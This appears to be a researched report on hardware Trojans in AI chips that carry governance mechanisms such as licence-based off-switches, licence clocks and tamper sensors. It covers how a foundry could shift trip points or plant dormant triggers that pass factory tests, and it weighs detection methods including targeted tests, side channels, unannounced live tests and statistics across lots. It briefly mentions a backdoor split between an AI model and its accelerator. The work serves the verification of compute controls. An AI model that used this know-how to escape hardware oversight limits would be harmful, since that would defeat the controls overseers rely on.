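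Even a failure in use would not prove sabotage, because an owner who sees a chip ageing too fast can't tell the cause from the ageing alone. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) lists three reasons why this might happen: the chip could be a used one sold as new, it could be a defective one that left the foundry without authorisation, or it could contain a parametric Trojan.

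Becker and colleagues made dopant-level Trojans a prominent research topic. Their main example was a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers. They changed the doping of selected transistors so that only 32 of the bits that determine each number were unpredictable. An attacker would have to try about 4 billion possibilities instead of about 3 × 10³⁸. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's standard randomness tests.

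The two tests missed the change for different reasons. Randomness tests check the output for patterns, but the last stage of this generator is a cipher, a circuit that scrambles its input. The output therefore looks patternless even if almost all of the input is predictable. The self-test runs the circuit on fixed inputs, reduces the results to a 32-bit checksum and compares it with the correct one. Dubrova and colleagues explain that an accidental fault has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of producing the correct checksum. But someone who knows the inputs in advance can use simulation to search for an alteration that produces it. They therefore propose choosing the test inputs only after the foundry has finished the chip.

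Unlike the shifted trip point in the example, this Trojan fixes parts of the generator at constant values, and a direct measurement of the affected transistors would probably have shown them far outside any tolerance. But the factory measures only its test structures and a few properties of each chip as a whole. A drastic change to a handful of transistors can therefore pass, as a slight change to all of them can, because the factory's readings stay within their limits.

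In a second design, Becker and colleagues changed only the power consumption of two gates. Every output stayed correct, so a functional test could not detect the change, but the altered power consumption revealed a secret key. They think a real attacker would probably find it hardest to reverse-engineer the design and learn the test procedure. Neither is much of an obstacle for a dishonest foundry, which receives the full layout and often runs the test program itself.

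Later work made the effect depend on the chip's operating conditions. In *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014) altered transistors in an encryption circuit so that it would occasionally make an error when the supply voltage was low. In a detailed simulation with the voltage 20 per cent below normal, the circuit made an error with a probability of 0.001, and an attacker could work out the secret key after about five such errors.

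*Temperature-Based Hardware Trojan For Ring-Oscillator-Based TRNGs* (Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar, 2019) describes a random-number generator altered to fail at high temperatures. The altered generator passed all seven reported randomness tests at 25 °C and 60 °C but failed four of them at 120 °C. The unaltered generator passed all seven at every temperature. A factory that ran these tests only at ordinary temperatures would have found nothing wrong.

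The altered generator passed three tests even at 120 °C, although its output was highly predictable at that temperature. Ghandali and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have an 85 per cent chance of finding a 128-bit key from the hot generator within about 34 million guesses, which an ordinary computer can make easily. Testing the chip hot therefore helps only if the factory also chooses the right statistical tests.

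In a 2016 study, Ghandali, Becker and their co-authors used rare inputs instead of heat to trigger errors. They altered a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers so that it gives a wrong answer only for specific pairs of numbers. Functional tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the about 18 billion billion possible pairs, since trying them all would take more than 580 years at a billion pairs per second.

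Together these papers show four gaps in ordinary testing. The factory tests a chip for a short time, in a limited range of conditions, on a tiny share of the possible inputs, and often with a procedure that the foundry knows beforehand. Factories limit testing because it is expensive and a limited test is usually good enough for accidental defects.

### Three parts of an enforcement circuit

How much a bias within tolerance matters depends on what the part measures. The analysis below is all inference, because it applies the arithmetic and research above to designs that nobody has built yet.

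#### A voltage or tamper sensor

A bias could make a sensor act a little late, which helps an attacker who causes a disturbance only slightly stronger than normal fluctuations. A careful probe through an enclosure wall might cause such a disturbance. The bias could not hide a drill that cuts the conducting mesh, because a broken conductor changes the resistance far more than any tolerance allows.

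A voltage sensor is safe as long as it acts before the logic it protects starts to make errors. Suppose the logic fails when the supply drops below 80 per cent of normal, and the factory accepts sensors that act anywhere between 85 and 95 per cent. A sensor shifted within this range still acts before the voltage falls far enough to cause an error. But the logic also has a tolerance. If slightly slower logic passes its speed test but fails at 87 per cent, a sensor set to 86 per cent acts too late, even though both parts are within their limits. The designer therefore has to assume that both parts are at their worst on the same chip. This assumption also covers faults of the kind that Kumar and colleagues simulated, provided that the sensor acts well before the supply is 20 per cent below normal.

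A saboteur might also shift the trip point the other way. A slightly oversensitive sensor gives false alarms, and in the strictest version of FlexHEG a false alarm destroys the chip. The limit would still hold, but the owner would lose the machine and might well demand that somebody disconnect the sensors.

#### A clock behind a time-limited licence

A slow clock lengthens the time-limited licences that Petrie and Aarne propose. But an error of a few per cent, small enough to stay within tolerance, adds only a few days to a 90-day licence, which would hardly justify corrupting a foundry.

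The tolerance could also be much tighter. Quartz oscillators typically keep time to within tens of parts per million. At 50 parts per million, the error over 90 days is about six and a half minutes. The crystal is a separate component, so using one means trusting another supplier, but an error of a few per cent would then be an obvious fault.

Some licences don't depend on time. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence permits a specified amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) counts clock cycles. A slow clock then doesn't help the owner, because the chip also works more slowly. The same paper suggests that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, which could be compared to detect tampering. This would reveal a change to one clock, but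 not if the foundry had slowed all of them in the same proportion.

#### A random-number source

A mild bias barely weakens the off-switch's random nonces. If each bit independently has a 52 per cent chance of being 1, instead of 50 per cent, the chance of guessing a 128-bit nonce rises from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to about 1 in 2¹²¹, which is still too small to help an attacker.

If the nonces' randomness collapsed to only 32 unpredictable bits, as in the generator that Becker and colleagues altered, a block would have about an even chance of repeating a nonce after generating 77,000 of them. With 128 unpredictable bits, reaching the same chance would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ nonces. Once nonces began to repeat, an owner who had kept old licences could start reusing them. One repeated nonce would not be enough to unlock the whole chip, since thousands of blocks each need a licence, but all the blocks would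 have the same weakness.

### What researchers have shown in silicon

Foundries can shift a transistor's threshold voltage on purpose, and they sell this as a service. A designer can order fast transistors with a low threshold voltage and others with a high threshold voltage that use less power, all on the same chip. Factories can also make circuits that differ only in their doping. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) examined a chip that uses such circuits legitimately, to make its design hard to copy.

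There is less evidence for complete parametric Trojans. Becker and colleagues don't report making a chip in their 2013 presentation, nor do Ghandali and colleagues in their 2019 paper on heat. Researchers have had two small encryption chips made with older manufacturing processes. These chips encrypt correctly but start to leak their keys when the clock runs faster. Their Trojans are only partly parametric. Altered transistors alone did not slow the signals enough, so the researchers added some delay elements, which an inspector could in principle find.

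Applying these experiments to a tamper sensor or a licence clock is still inference. Shifting the trip point requires the least inference, since foundries already know how to make that change. A Trojan that stays harmless in the test but takes effect in use is harder to build, because process variation also hinders the saboteur. The exact delays in the two encryption chips were unpredictable, so the Trojan was designed with a wide margin, which made it easier to notice. A foundry would probably need less margin, because it knows its own process far better than an outside team does.

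## Why can malicious behaviour stay hidden until a chip is in use?

Most hardware Trojans combine a trigger with a payload, which is the harm that follows when the trigger occurs, such as a corrupted result, a leaked key or an ignored safety limit. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats the trigger as optional, but according to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), every Trojan has both parts. The 2022 view fits the evidence better, since the random-number generator that Becker and colleagues altered was weak from first use.

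If the trigger doesn't occur during a functional test, the payload stays inactive, every output is correct and the chip passes. Dubrova and colleagues point out that factories generate their tests from the untampered design. These tests exercise the circuits that ought to be in the chip, so they would trigger an added one only by luck. Even then, the test would detect the tampering only if the payload changed an output that was being checked at that moment.

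A back door can also be split between an AI model and the accelerator that runs it, so that inspecting the model alone misses it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack.

### What a test would have to reproduce

*A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (Staub, Jha and Kapp, 2020) mentions triggers that depend on a user's input, another component's output, time or the chip's temperature. Sorting triggers by what makes them hard to reproduce is more useful to a tester.

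| Trigger | What the test would have to reproduce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A rare input | One particular value or combination of values | The number of possible values |
| A long sequence of events | The right events in the right order | Each extra step multiplies the possibilities |
| Elapsed time or wear | Months or years of use | A factory tests each chip for seconds or minutes |
| An environmental condition | The right temperature, voltage or clock speed | Each new condition means repeating the other tests |

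If a chip can undergo 1,000 different events, a tester has 1,000 single events to try but a billion ordered sequences of three. Operating conditions multiply in the same way. To cover every combination of five temperatures, five voltages and five clock speeds, a factory would have to run its whole test program 125 times.

Trojans that wait for a certain time are hard to trigger in testing for a different reason. Heat speeds up some kinds of wear, but it can't make a year of clock cycles pass in a minute. In *Bomberman*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues call these Trojans "ticking timebombs" and look for them in the design, before manufacture. This suits Trojans added by a dishonest designer, but it misses changes a foundry makes after the check.

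### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a Trojan reacts to one specific 64-bit value. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A tester running at a billion random values a second tries 3.6 × 10¹² in an hour, so its chance of hitting the right one is about 2 in 10 million. Running different tests on 100,000 chips with the same Trojan would raise the chance to about 2 per cent, but no factory tests each chip with random values for an hour.

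Each extra bit in the value halves the tester's chance of hitting it. The same tester could try every 32-bit value in about four seconds, but after an hour it would have only about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of hitting a particular 128-bit value. Digital signatures are typically hundreds of bits long, so if a dishonest foundry had made a licence check accept one particular false signature, testing the check with random signatures would almost certainly not reveal it.

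### Tests aimed at rare events

Targeted tests do better than random ones because they start from the design. An engineer simulates the circuit, finds internal signals that seldom take a particular value, and works out inputs that produce those values. This assumes that a saboteur will build the trigger from such signals, because their rare values hardly ever occur together by accident.

Testers may still have many combinations of rare signals to cover. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a circuit with 150 rare signals and a trigger that needs four of them at once, which allows about 20 million combinations. But one input can force many rare signals at once and so cover many combinations. Gohil and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to find large groups of rare signals that can occur together, then used a solver to compute an input for each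 group.

A simulation tested the new method on eight circuits, with 100 randomly placed Trojans in each. In the largest circuit, a small processor with about 23,500 gates, neither 25,000 random tests nor 796 tests from a standard industrial tool set off any Trojans. The new method set off 97 with 1,304 tests, while an older targeted method set off all 100 but needed 25,000 tests. On the three circuits where the new method did worst, it set off between 80 and 85.

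These results are impressive, but they depend on assumptions that favour the tester. The tester needs an untampered description of the circuit, which the design firm has but the buyer usually lacks. The trigger must also consist of signals that the method classes as rare. A trigger that waits for one specific 64-bit value would not qualify if each bit is 1 half the time, even though that exact value almost never occurs. The Trojans were also placed at random, whereas a real saboteur could design one to evade the published method.

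Gohil and colleagues also assume full scan access. A scan chain is a test feature that lets a tester load values directly into a chip's storage cells and read them out. According to *TroLL* (2023), scan access lets a tester break a sequence trigger into single steps and try each one separately. But the chain includes only the cells that the designer connected to it. If a foundry adds storage cells to keep track of a sequence or of time, the tester can't set them through the chain.

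Some enforcement circuits are small enough that testing them thoroughly on their own looks feasible. Petrie estimates that the signature-checking circuit that makes up most of an off-switch block needs roughly 9,000 gates, so a block is smaller than the processor in the experiment. However, the trigger could depend on signals from anywhere else in the accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors.

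In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to help buyers who don't have the design. They identified events that rarely happen inside an open-source processor and had a language model write programs to trigger them. They then ran these programs on two other processors, treating the internals of both as unknown. The programs triggered more than 80 per cent of the rarest events, which the paper defines as those active in at most about 5 per cent of clock cycles. For sequences of events on one of the processors, coverage ranged from about 60 per cent in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100 per cent in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic.

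The researchers simulated both processors from open-source designs, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on a commercial chip. Hasan and colleagues expect coverage to drop when a chip has features that their reference design lacks, and there may be no public design close enough to a leading AI accelerator to use as a reference. Hasan's team, like Gohil's, counts the triggers that would have gone off, and a tester would notice fewer Trojans than that.

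### Self-tests and their signatures

Many chips can test themselves. Li, Carlsson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Logic BIST* that more of them should, because some hidden defects survive even burn-in, which stresses new chips so that weak ones fail early. A generator on the chip usually produces the test patterns from a fixed starting value. Complete test data for a large design can run to several gigabits, so the chip stores only the expected checksum of all the responses, called the signature.

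Dubrova and colleagues illustrate how this compression can hide a deliberate change, using a toy example with a small random-number generator, eight test patterns and a 4-bit signature. They fix one of the generator's four storage cells at 0, which makes its output twice as easy to guess. Five of the eight responses are now wrong, and so is the running signature after each of the first seven patterns. After the eighth, the signature happens to match the correct one, so the chip passes. With a 32-bit signature, finding a match takes about 2 billion simulations on average, which is manageable.

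Dubrova and colleagues describe two ways to choose the test patterns only after manufacture. In the first, the buyer or a trusted company programs a key into the finished chip to set the generator's starting value. Whoever chooses the key also works out the matching signature by simulation and stores it on the chip. The key doesn't have to stay secret afterwards, because the saboteur can no longer change the silicon, and the buyer can replace the key after a repair. In the second, a remote server sends a different starting value for each test, receives the signature and decides whether the chip has passed. This needs more communication, but successive tests cover different faults.

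The remote version looks safer against tampering by the foundry. In the keyed version, the chip compares the signatures using a circuit that the foundry built. In the remote version, a server compares them, so an altered chip has to produce the right signature for a starting value that nobody knew in advance. Dubrova and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could get round either method.

Both methods help against a change that is active during the test, but they do little against a dormant Trojan. New pseudo-random patterns are still random tests, with the poor odds worked out above. If the trigger doesn't occur, the responses and the signature are both correct.

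### Limits that seldom act

Enforcement circuits make this problem worse because they are meant to act rarely. If an owner renews every licence on time, an off-switch may run for years without stopping anything, and from outside it would look the same as one that no longer works.

Chemical plants have the same difficulty with emergency shutdown systems. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, distinguishes failures that cause an unnecessary shutdown from dangerous ones that prevent a necessary one. A dangerous failure can go undetected, and the chance that one has occurred grows with time. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* mentions systems that turned out to contain dangerous failures and that nobody had tested since installation. The remedy is to trigger the system deliberately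 at regular intervals. HSE advises doing this much more often than real emergencies occur, so that a test finds the fault before the system is needed.

If random wear disables 2 per cent of cut-offs a year, yearly testing with prompt repair would leave roughly 1 per cent broken at any moment, because a fault would last about six months on average. Without tests, about 18 per cent would be broken after ten years. This arithmetic doesn't apply to sabotage, because a Trojan may be in every chip from the start, and repeating a test that doesn't trigger it won't reveal it.

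Every power-on would be a live test of Petrie's off-switch, because the chip should refuse to work until licences arrive. The licensing authority could check the rest of the mechanism by letting an allowance run out in the middle of a job.

Having many blocks makes the off-switch harder to test thoroughly. One halted block is enough to spoil a computation, so a chip may stop when all its licences run out even if only a few of its blocks halt as they should. To check every block, a tester would have to license all the others, withhold one licence, confirm that the computation fails, and repeat this for each block. At one block a minute, testing 10,000 blocks would take about a week.

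A full live test of a FlexHEG tamper sensor could destroy the chip. Testers could check the sensor without triggering the fuses, but this would be a partial test. In an example from HSE's guidance, partial tests are supplemented by a full test only every four years. By the end of that period, the part that partial tests skip accounts for most of the risk of failure.

Live tests also delay the owner's work. *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing* (2024) describes a way to run self-tests alongside a chip's normal work, which suits cars, where a safety standard calls for tests in the field. But testing a cut-off means stopping the chip, and one stopped chip may hold up a training run on thousands of others. O'Gara and colleagues describe a variant that would be less disruptive, in which a chip with an expired licence keeps running at reduced capacity.

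### When a chip can recognise a test

A live test is weaker if it differs from ordinary use in a way the chip can detect. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. A sabotaged chip could similarly enforce its safety limit only during tests.

Some tests are easy for a chip to detect. When the random-number generator that Becker and colleagues studied tests itself, the chip disconnects the source of noise and substitutes test patterns. The test therefore provides no information about the noise source, and a Trojan could easily detect the test from this switch. A Trojan could also detect a test that follows a fixed timetable or uses a special test program.

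Licence tests can avoid this. The authority can withhold a renewal at a random time, during an ordinary job and without warning the owner. Inside the chip, the test is then identical to a real refusal. Someone other than the owner has to check that the chip stopped, because an owner who wants to escape the limit could falsely report that it did.

Unannounced tests in a working data centre would catch some Trojans that factory tests miss, such as one that disables the limit after a certain time or at the temperatures and voltages of normal use. They wouldn't catch a Trojan that suspends the limit only after a secret input. The chip enforces the limit, whether or not it is being tested, until someone supplies that input, and an owner who knows the input can wait until the test is over.

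Staub and colleagues recommend monitoring chips during use as well as testing them, since tests are unlikely to find every Trojan. For a licence limit, an outside monitor could compare a data centre's electricity use with the licences it has received. If the machines keep drawing full power after their licences run out, the limit has probably failed, whatever triggered the failure.

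## What can electrical tests on finished chips detect?

Even a dormant Trojan circuit leaks a little current and adds electrical load to the wires it touches. Engineers call these effects side channels because they carry information about a chip's workings without appearing in its outputs. A buyer can measure them without taking the chip apart and compare the set of readings, called a fingerprint, with a reference. This can reveal a Trojan even when every output is correct, provided the change is large compared with the natural differences between chips. Many possible changes to an enforcement circuit would be far too small to detect this way.

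### What each measurement senses

A power test measures the current a chip draws. Transistors leak some current even when they aren't switching, so an added circuit slightly increases the chip's current even while it waits for its trigger. Process variation hides this increase, because untampered chips also leak different amounts. According to *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023), a Trojan smaller than 0.1 per cent of the circuit makes a negligible difference to the supply current. In an H100, 0.1 per cent is 80 million transistors, enough for at least 2,000 of Petrie's off-switch blocks.

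Testers can improve these odds somewhat. The extra leakage depends on the input, and most inputs reveal too little of it, so *Statistical Screening for IC Trojan Detection* (Gwon, Kung and colleagues, 2012) uses statistics to choose which ones to test. Testers can also combine measurements. For example, fast transistors usually leak more, so a chip that leaks more than expected for its speed should be examined further.

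Delay tests measure how long signals take to cross the chip. Jin and Makris proposed using these times as a fingerprint for detecting Trojans (*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, 2008). According to *LASCA*, a Trojan's trigger slows the gate that drives it by adding an electrical load, and its payload adds the delay of its own gates to the path it interferes with. The load is present even if the Trojan is never triggered. Voltage noise, process variation and gradual drift in the factory's process also change delays. A delay test cannot detect a Trojan that touches none of the measured paths.

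Electromagnetic tests measure the fields around a chip's currents. A small probe can examine one area at a time, so a Trojan has to stand out only from nearby circuits rather than from the whole chip. However, the reading changes with the probe's position, and the fields blur with distance from the silicon.

A tester can also aim a radio signal at the chip and record the reflection, which varies because switching inside the chip changes its impedance. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses this effect to look for Trojans. An added circuit alters the impedance of the wires it connects to, so the method is promising for detecting Trojans that are waiting for a trigger.

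### Experiments from 2007 to 2026

In *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) adapted a technique that code-breakers use to extract secret keys from a chip's power consumption. They proposed measuring a few chips from a batch, taking those chips apart to check that they were genuine, and using their readings as the reference for the rest. In simulations of circuits' power use, the method detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

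This was a strong result for a first attempt, but it came from simulations, not manufactured chips. The team also expected that finding even smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design. An H100 has hundreds of times as many transistors, about 80 billion, and one ten-thousandth of that is still 8 million.

Fifteen years later, Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, made magnetic images of a real chip. They placed a thin diamond on the silicon and lit it with a green laser. Defects near the diamond's surface glow red, and the glow changes with the magnetic field. A camera turned the glow into a 600 by 600 pixel image showing where current was flowing across an area 3.7 millimetres square. The chip was an FPGA, whose logic the user can rewire after manufacture, so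 the researchers could load a clean circuit and then the same circuit with a Trojan.

The researchers took 80 measurements of each version and had a neural network sort the unlabelled measurements into groups. The sorting was 87 per cent accurate for Trojans added to an encryption circuit. The network wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the clean measurements, missed 2 per cent of the Trojan ones, and left another 10 per cent unsorted as noise. In separate tests on simple triggers of many sizes, it missed 37 per cent.

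The smallest trigger in the encryption circuit was 0.5 per cent of the circuit's size. The researchers detected it from changes in the power supply and wiring, but left it out of the averages because it lay outside the microscope's field of view. They had also removed the chip's packaging to get the diamond closer to the silicon. Most importantly, they loaded both circuits into one FPGA, which removes the differences between chips that make Trojans hard to find in a real shipment. They left the effect of this process variation, which comparing several chips would reveal, to a future study.

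Power tests are easier to automate. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, recorded the power use of a small microcontroller while it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of the unaltered device and used 400 more to set the alarm level. The network flagged 93.2 per cent of 2,000 recordings of the altered device, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

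All the recordings came from one device in one session, so 93.2 per cent is a share of recordings, although Thummala and colleagues describe it as a share of devices. The alterations were also to the firmware, not the silicon. The alterations gave very different results when tested separately.

| Change to the firmware | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Extra work after one particular input value | 100% |
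| Delay added after the encryption | 99.8% |
| One bit flipped in the output | 52.6% |
| Hidden command, not used during the test | 0% |

The hidden command did not affect power use because the test never ran it. Power tests, like functional tests, can therefore miss tampering that stays inactive until it is triggered.

The false-alarm rate also matters, even when it is low. If a buyer screens 100,000 untampered chips, a rate of 1 per cent produces 1,000 false alarms. Thummala and colleagues estimate that a forensic examination takes days to weeks per device, so examining all the flagged chips could take a laboratory years.

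Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, studied Trojans that are always on. They recorded the electromagnetic emissions of an encryption circuit on an FPGA and looked for frequencies that stayed steady from one run to the next, first in short time windows and then in longer ones. The clean circuit's pattern changed with the length of the window and from run to run. A Trojan that leaked the encryption key produced a complex pattern that hardly changed. Another Trojan, a ring oscillator of 101 gates, produced such a pattern only in the shorter windows. These differences look clear, but the paper reports them as trends, without rates of detection or false alarms, so it is not yet known how the method would perform on a shipment.

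Moving from simulations to measurements on real devices is progress, but the 2022 and 2026 experiments used small or reprogrammable chips. None of them shows how often a test would give a false alarm across thousands of separately manufactured AI processors.

### The golden-chip problem

A chip's fingerprint must be compared with that of a golden chip, meaning one known to be untampered, but it is hard to be sure that any chip qualifies. If a foundry makes the same change to every chip, a reference chip from that foundry has the change too, and the fingerprints match. The comparison works if the foundry alters only some chips and the reference happens to be a clean one.

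The 2007 proposal deals with this by taking the reference chips apart. This can confirm that they are genuine only if the examination would reveal the change, and altered doping is harder to detect than added wires. A chip from another foundry would be an independent reference, but it would differ in almost every electrical property because no two foundries use the same process.

*Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) points out that process variation can conceal a small Trojan even when the tester has genuine golden chips as references. The tester then knows how the average untampered chip measures, but an altered chip still falls within the normal range.

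A simulation can replace the physical reference. The tester calculates what the trusted design should emit or how fast its signals should travel, then compares the result with measurements of the chip. This requires access to the design, which most buyers lack, and an accurate model of the manufacturing process. The foundry supplies that model, so a dishonest foundry could adjust the reference as well as the chip.

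### Methods without a golden chip

Process monitors are simple test structures, such as single transistors or small oscillators, that show how a particular wafer turned out. A tester measures them and uses a statistical model to predict the fingerprint an honest chip from that wafer should have. *LASCA* cites a 2014 paper by Liu and others on statistical fingerprinting without golden chips. Such predictions reduce the effect of process variation, since the tester no longer has to allow for every wafer the foundry might produce.

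This works if the foundry alters the circuit but not the monitors. If it weakened selected transistors in a tamper sensor, the monitors would still read normally and the sensor's reading would not match the prediction. But if it shifted the whole process, the monitor readings would shift too. They would look like readings from a slightly unusual wafer, and the model would predict exactly the altered sensor reading.

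Self-referencing compares a chip with itself. A tester can compare two regions that should behave alike, or have the chip repeat the same operations and check that it draws the same current each time. The second approach suits Trojans that count events, because their internal state changes between repetitions. *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise* (Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2017) deals with such Trojans, which wait for a sequence of rare events. Self-referencing cancels most of the variation between chips, but it also hides any change that affects both sides of the comparison equally, such as a shift in every sensor on the chip.

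The two electromagnetic methods from 2026 rely on assumptions about how Trojan-free circuits behave. Tahghigh and Salmani assume that a Trojan-free circuit's emissions look different over short and long periods. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) sorts measurements into groups, and its Trojan-free circuit produced a single group. A second group would suggest that the circuit sometimes behaves differently, but it can appear only if the Trojan is active during some of the measurements. A Trojan-free AI processor has many normal operating modes, so both methods would need to be tested on one before anyone relied on them.

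Ashok and colleagues propose sorting a large number of chips by their magnetic images, then opening one chip from each group and comparing it with the design. None of the chips has to be clean. If the foundry altered them all in the same way, they would form one group, and opening a single chip could expose the change. But tampering has to cause larger differences than natural variation does, or altered and unaltered chips will end up in the same group. Ashok and colleagues exclude doping changes and analogue Trojans, the changes most relevant to a shifted trip point, from their method. The approach is more promising for dormant logic. Their comparison with earlier work lists 100 per cent accuracy for a backscattering method that also sorts without a golden chip, again on an FPGA.

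In *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2016) compare whole production lots. They assume that a Trojan affects an entire lot, never just one device. Sensors spread across each chip map its supply voltage, and averaging over many chips reduces the effect of random differences between them. They tested the method on 24 FPGA boards. Ashok and colleagues object to detection circuits of this kind because an attacker at the foundry can alter them too. Measuring from outside the chip avoids that problem but gives less detail.

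Some methods advertised as needing no golden chip still need something similar. Thummala and colleagues say their method needs no trusted reference hardware, but its training recordings must come from "authenticated benign devices". If the supplier of those devices has altered them, the network learns to classify the alteration as normal.

### Measuring trip points across lots

A tester concerned about a particular trip point can measure it directly instead of looking for its effect on the chip's power use. In the earlier invented example, the foundry raised the average trip point from 1.00 to 1.02. The standard deviation was 0.01 among chips within a lot and also 0.01 among lot averages. Nearly every altered chip passed on its own, but the average of many chips gives better evidence of the shift.

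Suppose the tester measures *n* chips from each of *k* lots. The average of all the readings has a standard deviation of

*S* = √(0.01² ÷ *k* + 0.01² ÷ (*k* × *n*)).

The first part comes from differences between lots and the second from differences between chips in a lot. Measuring more chips per lot reduces only the second part. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent, the tester raises an alarm when the average is more than 2.33 × *S* above 1.00, because only 1 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution lies further up than that. The chance of detecting the shift is then

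Φ(0.02 ÷ *S* − 2.33),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell-shaped distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations from its average.

With one lot and a very large number of chips, *S* is 0.01 and the alarm level is 1.0233. The altered lots are centred on 1.02, a third of a standard deviation below the alarm level, so only about 37 per cent of them exceed it. Measuring more chips from the same lot wouldn't help, because the tester would know the lot's average almost exactly but still couldn't tell whether it was naturally high or the foundry had raised it.

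| Lots measured | Detected with 1 chip per lot | With 10 chips per lot | With very many chips per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 64% | 69% |
| 4 | 69% | 93% | 95% |
| 6 | 87% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 11 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sixty chips from six lots are therefore far more informative than any number from one lot. Even 11 chips are enough if each comes from a different lot. The lots should be spread over time, because consecutive lots may share the same drift, which reduces the number that are effectively independent.

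A more cautious saboteur could make a smaller shift. The number of lots needed to detect it grows with the square of the reduction, so halving the shift to 0.01 means measuring about 22 lots instead of six. That is still feasible for a large order. If a lot yields 1,000 usable chips, an order of 100,000 comes from about 100 lots.

The calculation is valid only if the tester knows the average for untampered chips from a trusted source. If the foundry has shifted every lot from the start, the lots still vary by the usual 0.01, so comparing them won't reveal the shift. A tester who uses the average of all the lots as the reference will conclude that 1.02 is normal.

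A design value or simulation can supply the missing reference, but its error limits how often testing can detect tampering. Suppose the foundry's average for untampered chips could differ from the simulated average with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even a tester who measured every lot the foundry ever made would detect the 0.02 shift only 37 per cent of the time, because measuring more chips doesn't reduce the error in the reference. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.005 would raise this maximum to about 95 per cent, so a more accurate reference may improve detection more than a larger sample would.

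If the foundry began shifting the trip points partway through production, the tester does not need to know the true average. Comparing 11 lots from before the change with 11 from after it would detect the 0.02 shift about 99 per cent of the time, again with 1 per cent false alarms. The tester would need a reason to divide the lots at that date, such as a new owner, a revised recipe or a new law that made the limit binding. Trying every possible date would cause more false alarms.

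Averages are almost useless when the foundry alters only a few chips. If it shifts 1 per cent of the chips by 0.02, the overall average moves by just 0.0002, and the tester would need about 54,000 lots to detect that reliably. The altered chips don't stand out individually, since about 2 per cent of the unaltered chips in any lot are at least 0.02 above its average. A few weakened sensors would not help much in running thousands of processors without a limit, but they would be more useful to somebody who needs to open only a few enclosures and can make sure of getting the altered chips.

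Comparing lots needn't be expensive, because factories already collect much of the data. Al Shaikh and colleagues propose combining design, manufacturing and testing records to trace an anomaly back to the stage that caused it. Their method needs no extra circuitry on the chip. But a dishonest foundry could falsify its records, so the tester has to measure at least some chips independently, and somebody other than the foundry has to choose them.

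### What each method can find

Electrical tests can detect some substituted chips. A chip with a different design usually has a very different fingerprint, and a used chip sold as new tends to be slower because its transistors have aged. *Golden-Chip Free Side Channel Delay Analysis Test* (2021) therefore uses delay measurements to look for recycled chips as well as Trojans. An unused chip of the same design, perhaps from an unauthorised production run, would look normal. To tell it from the chip the buyer ordered, a tester would need a way to identify individual chips, such as a PUF, a circuit whose responses depend on its own process variation.

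The following ratings are a judgement based on the experiments and calculations above, since nobody has tested all these methods on the same chips.

| Method | Shift within tolerance | Small added circuit | Dormant logic | Substituted chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power fingerprint | Very unlikely | Unlikely below about 0.1% of the chip | Only through its leakage | Likely if the design differs |
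| Delay fingerprint | Only if it clearly slows a measured path | Possible if it touches a measured path | Possible, since the added load is always present | Likely if the design differs or the chip has aged |
| Electromagnetic or magnetic map | Unlikely | Possible, down to about 0.5% of a small circuit in the laboratory | Possible for larger triggers | Likely if the design differs |
| Backscattering | Untested | Promising on FPGAs | Promising on FPGAs | Likely if the design differs |
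| Prediction from process monitors | Possible if the monitors have not shifted too | Better than the same fingerprint without monitors | Same limits as the fingerprint it predicts | Likely if the design differs |
| Self-referencing | No, if the whole chip has shifted | Possible if it affects one region or one repetition | Only if its state changes during the test | No |
| Trip points across lots | Yes, with enough lots and a trusted average | Only if it moves the trip point | No | Only if the substitutes have a different average |

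## What can imaging a chip reveal, and how many chips must be examined?

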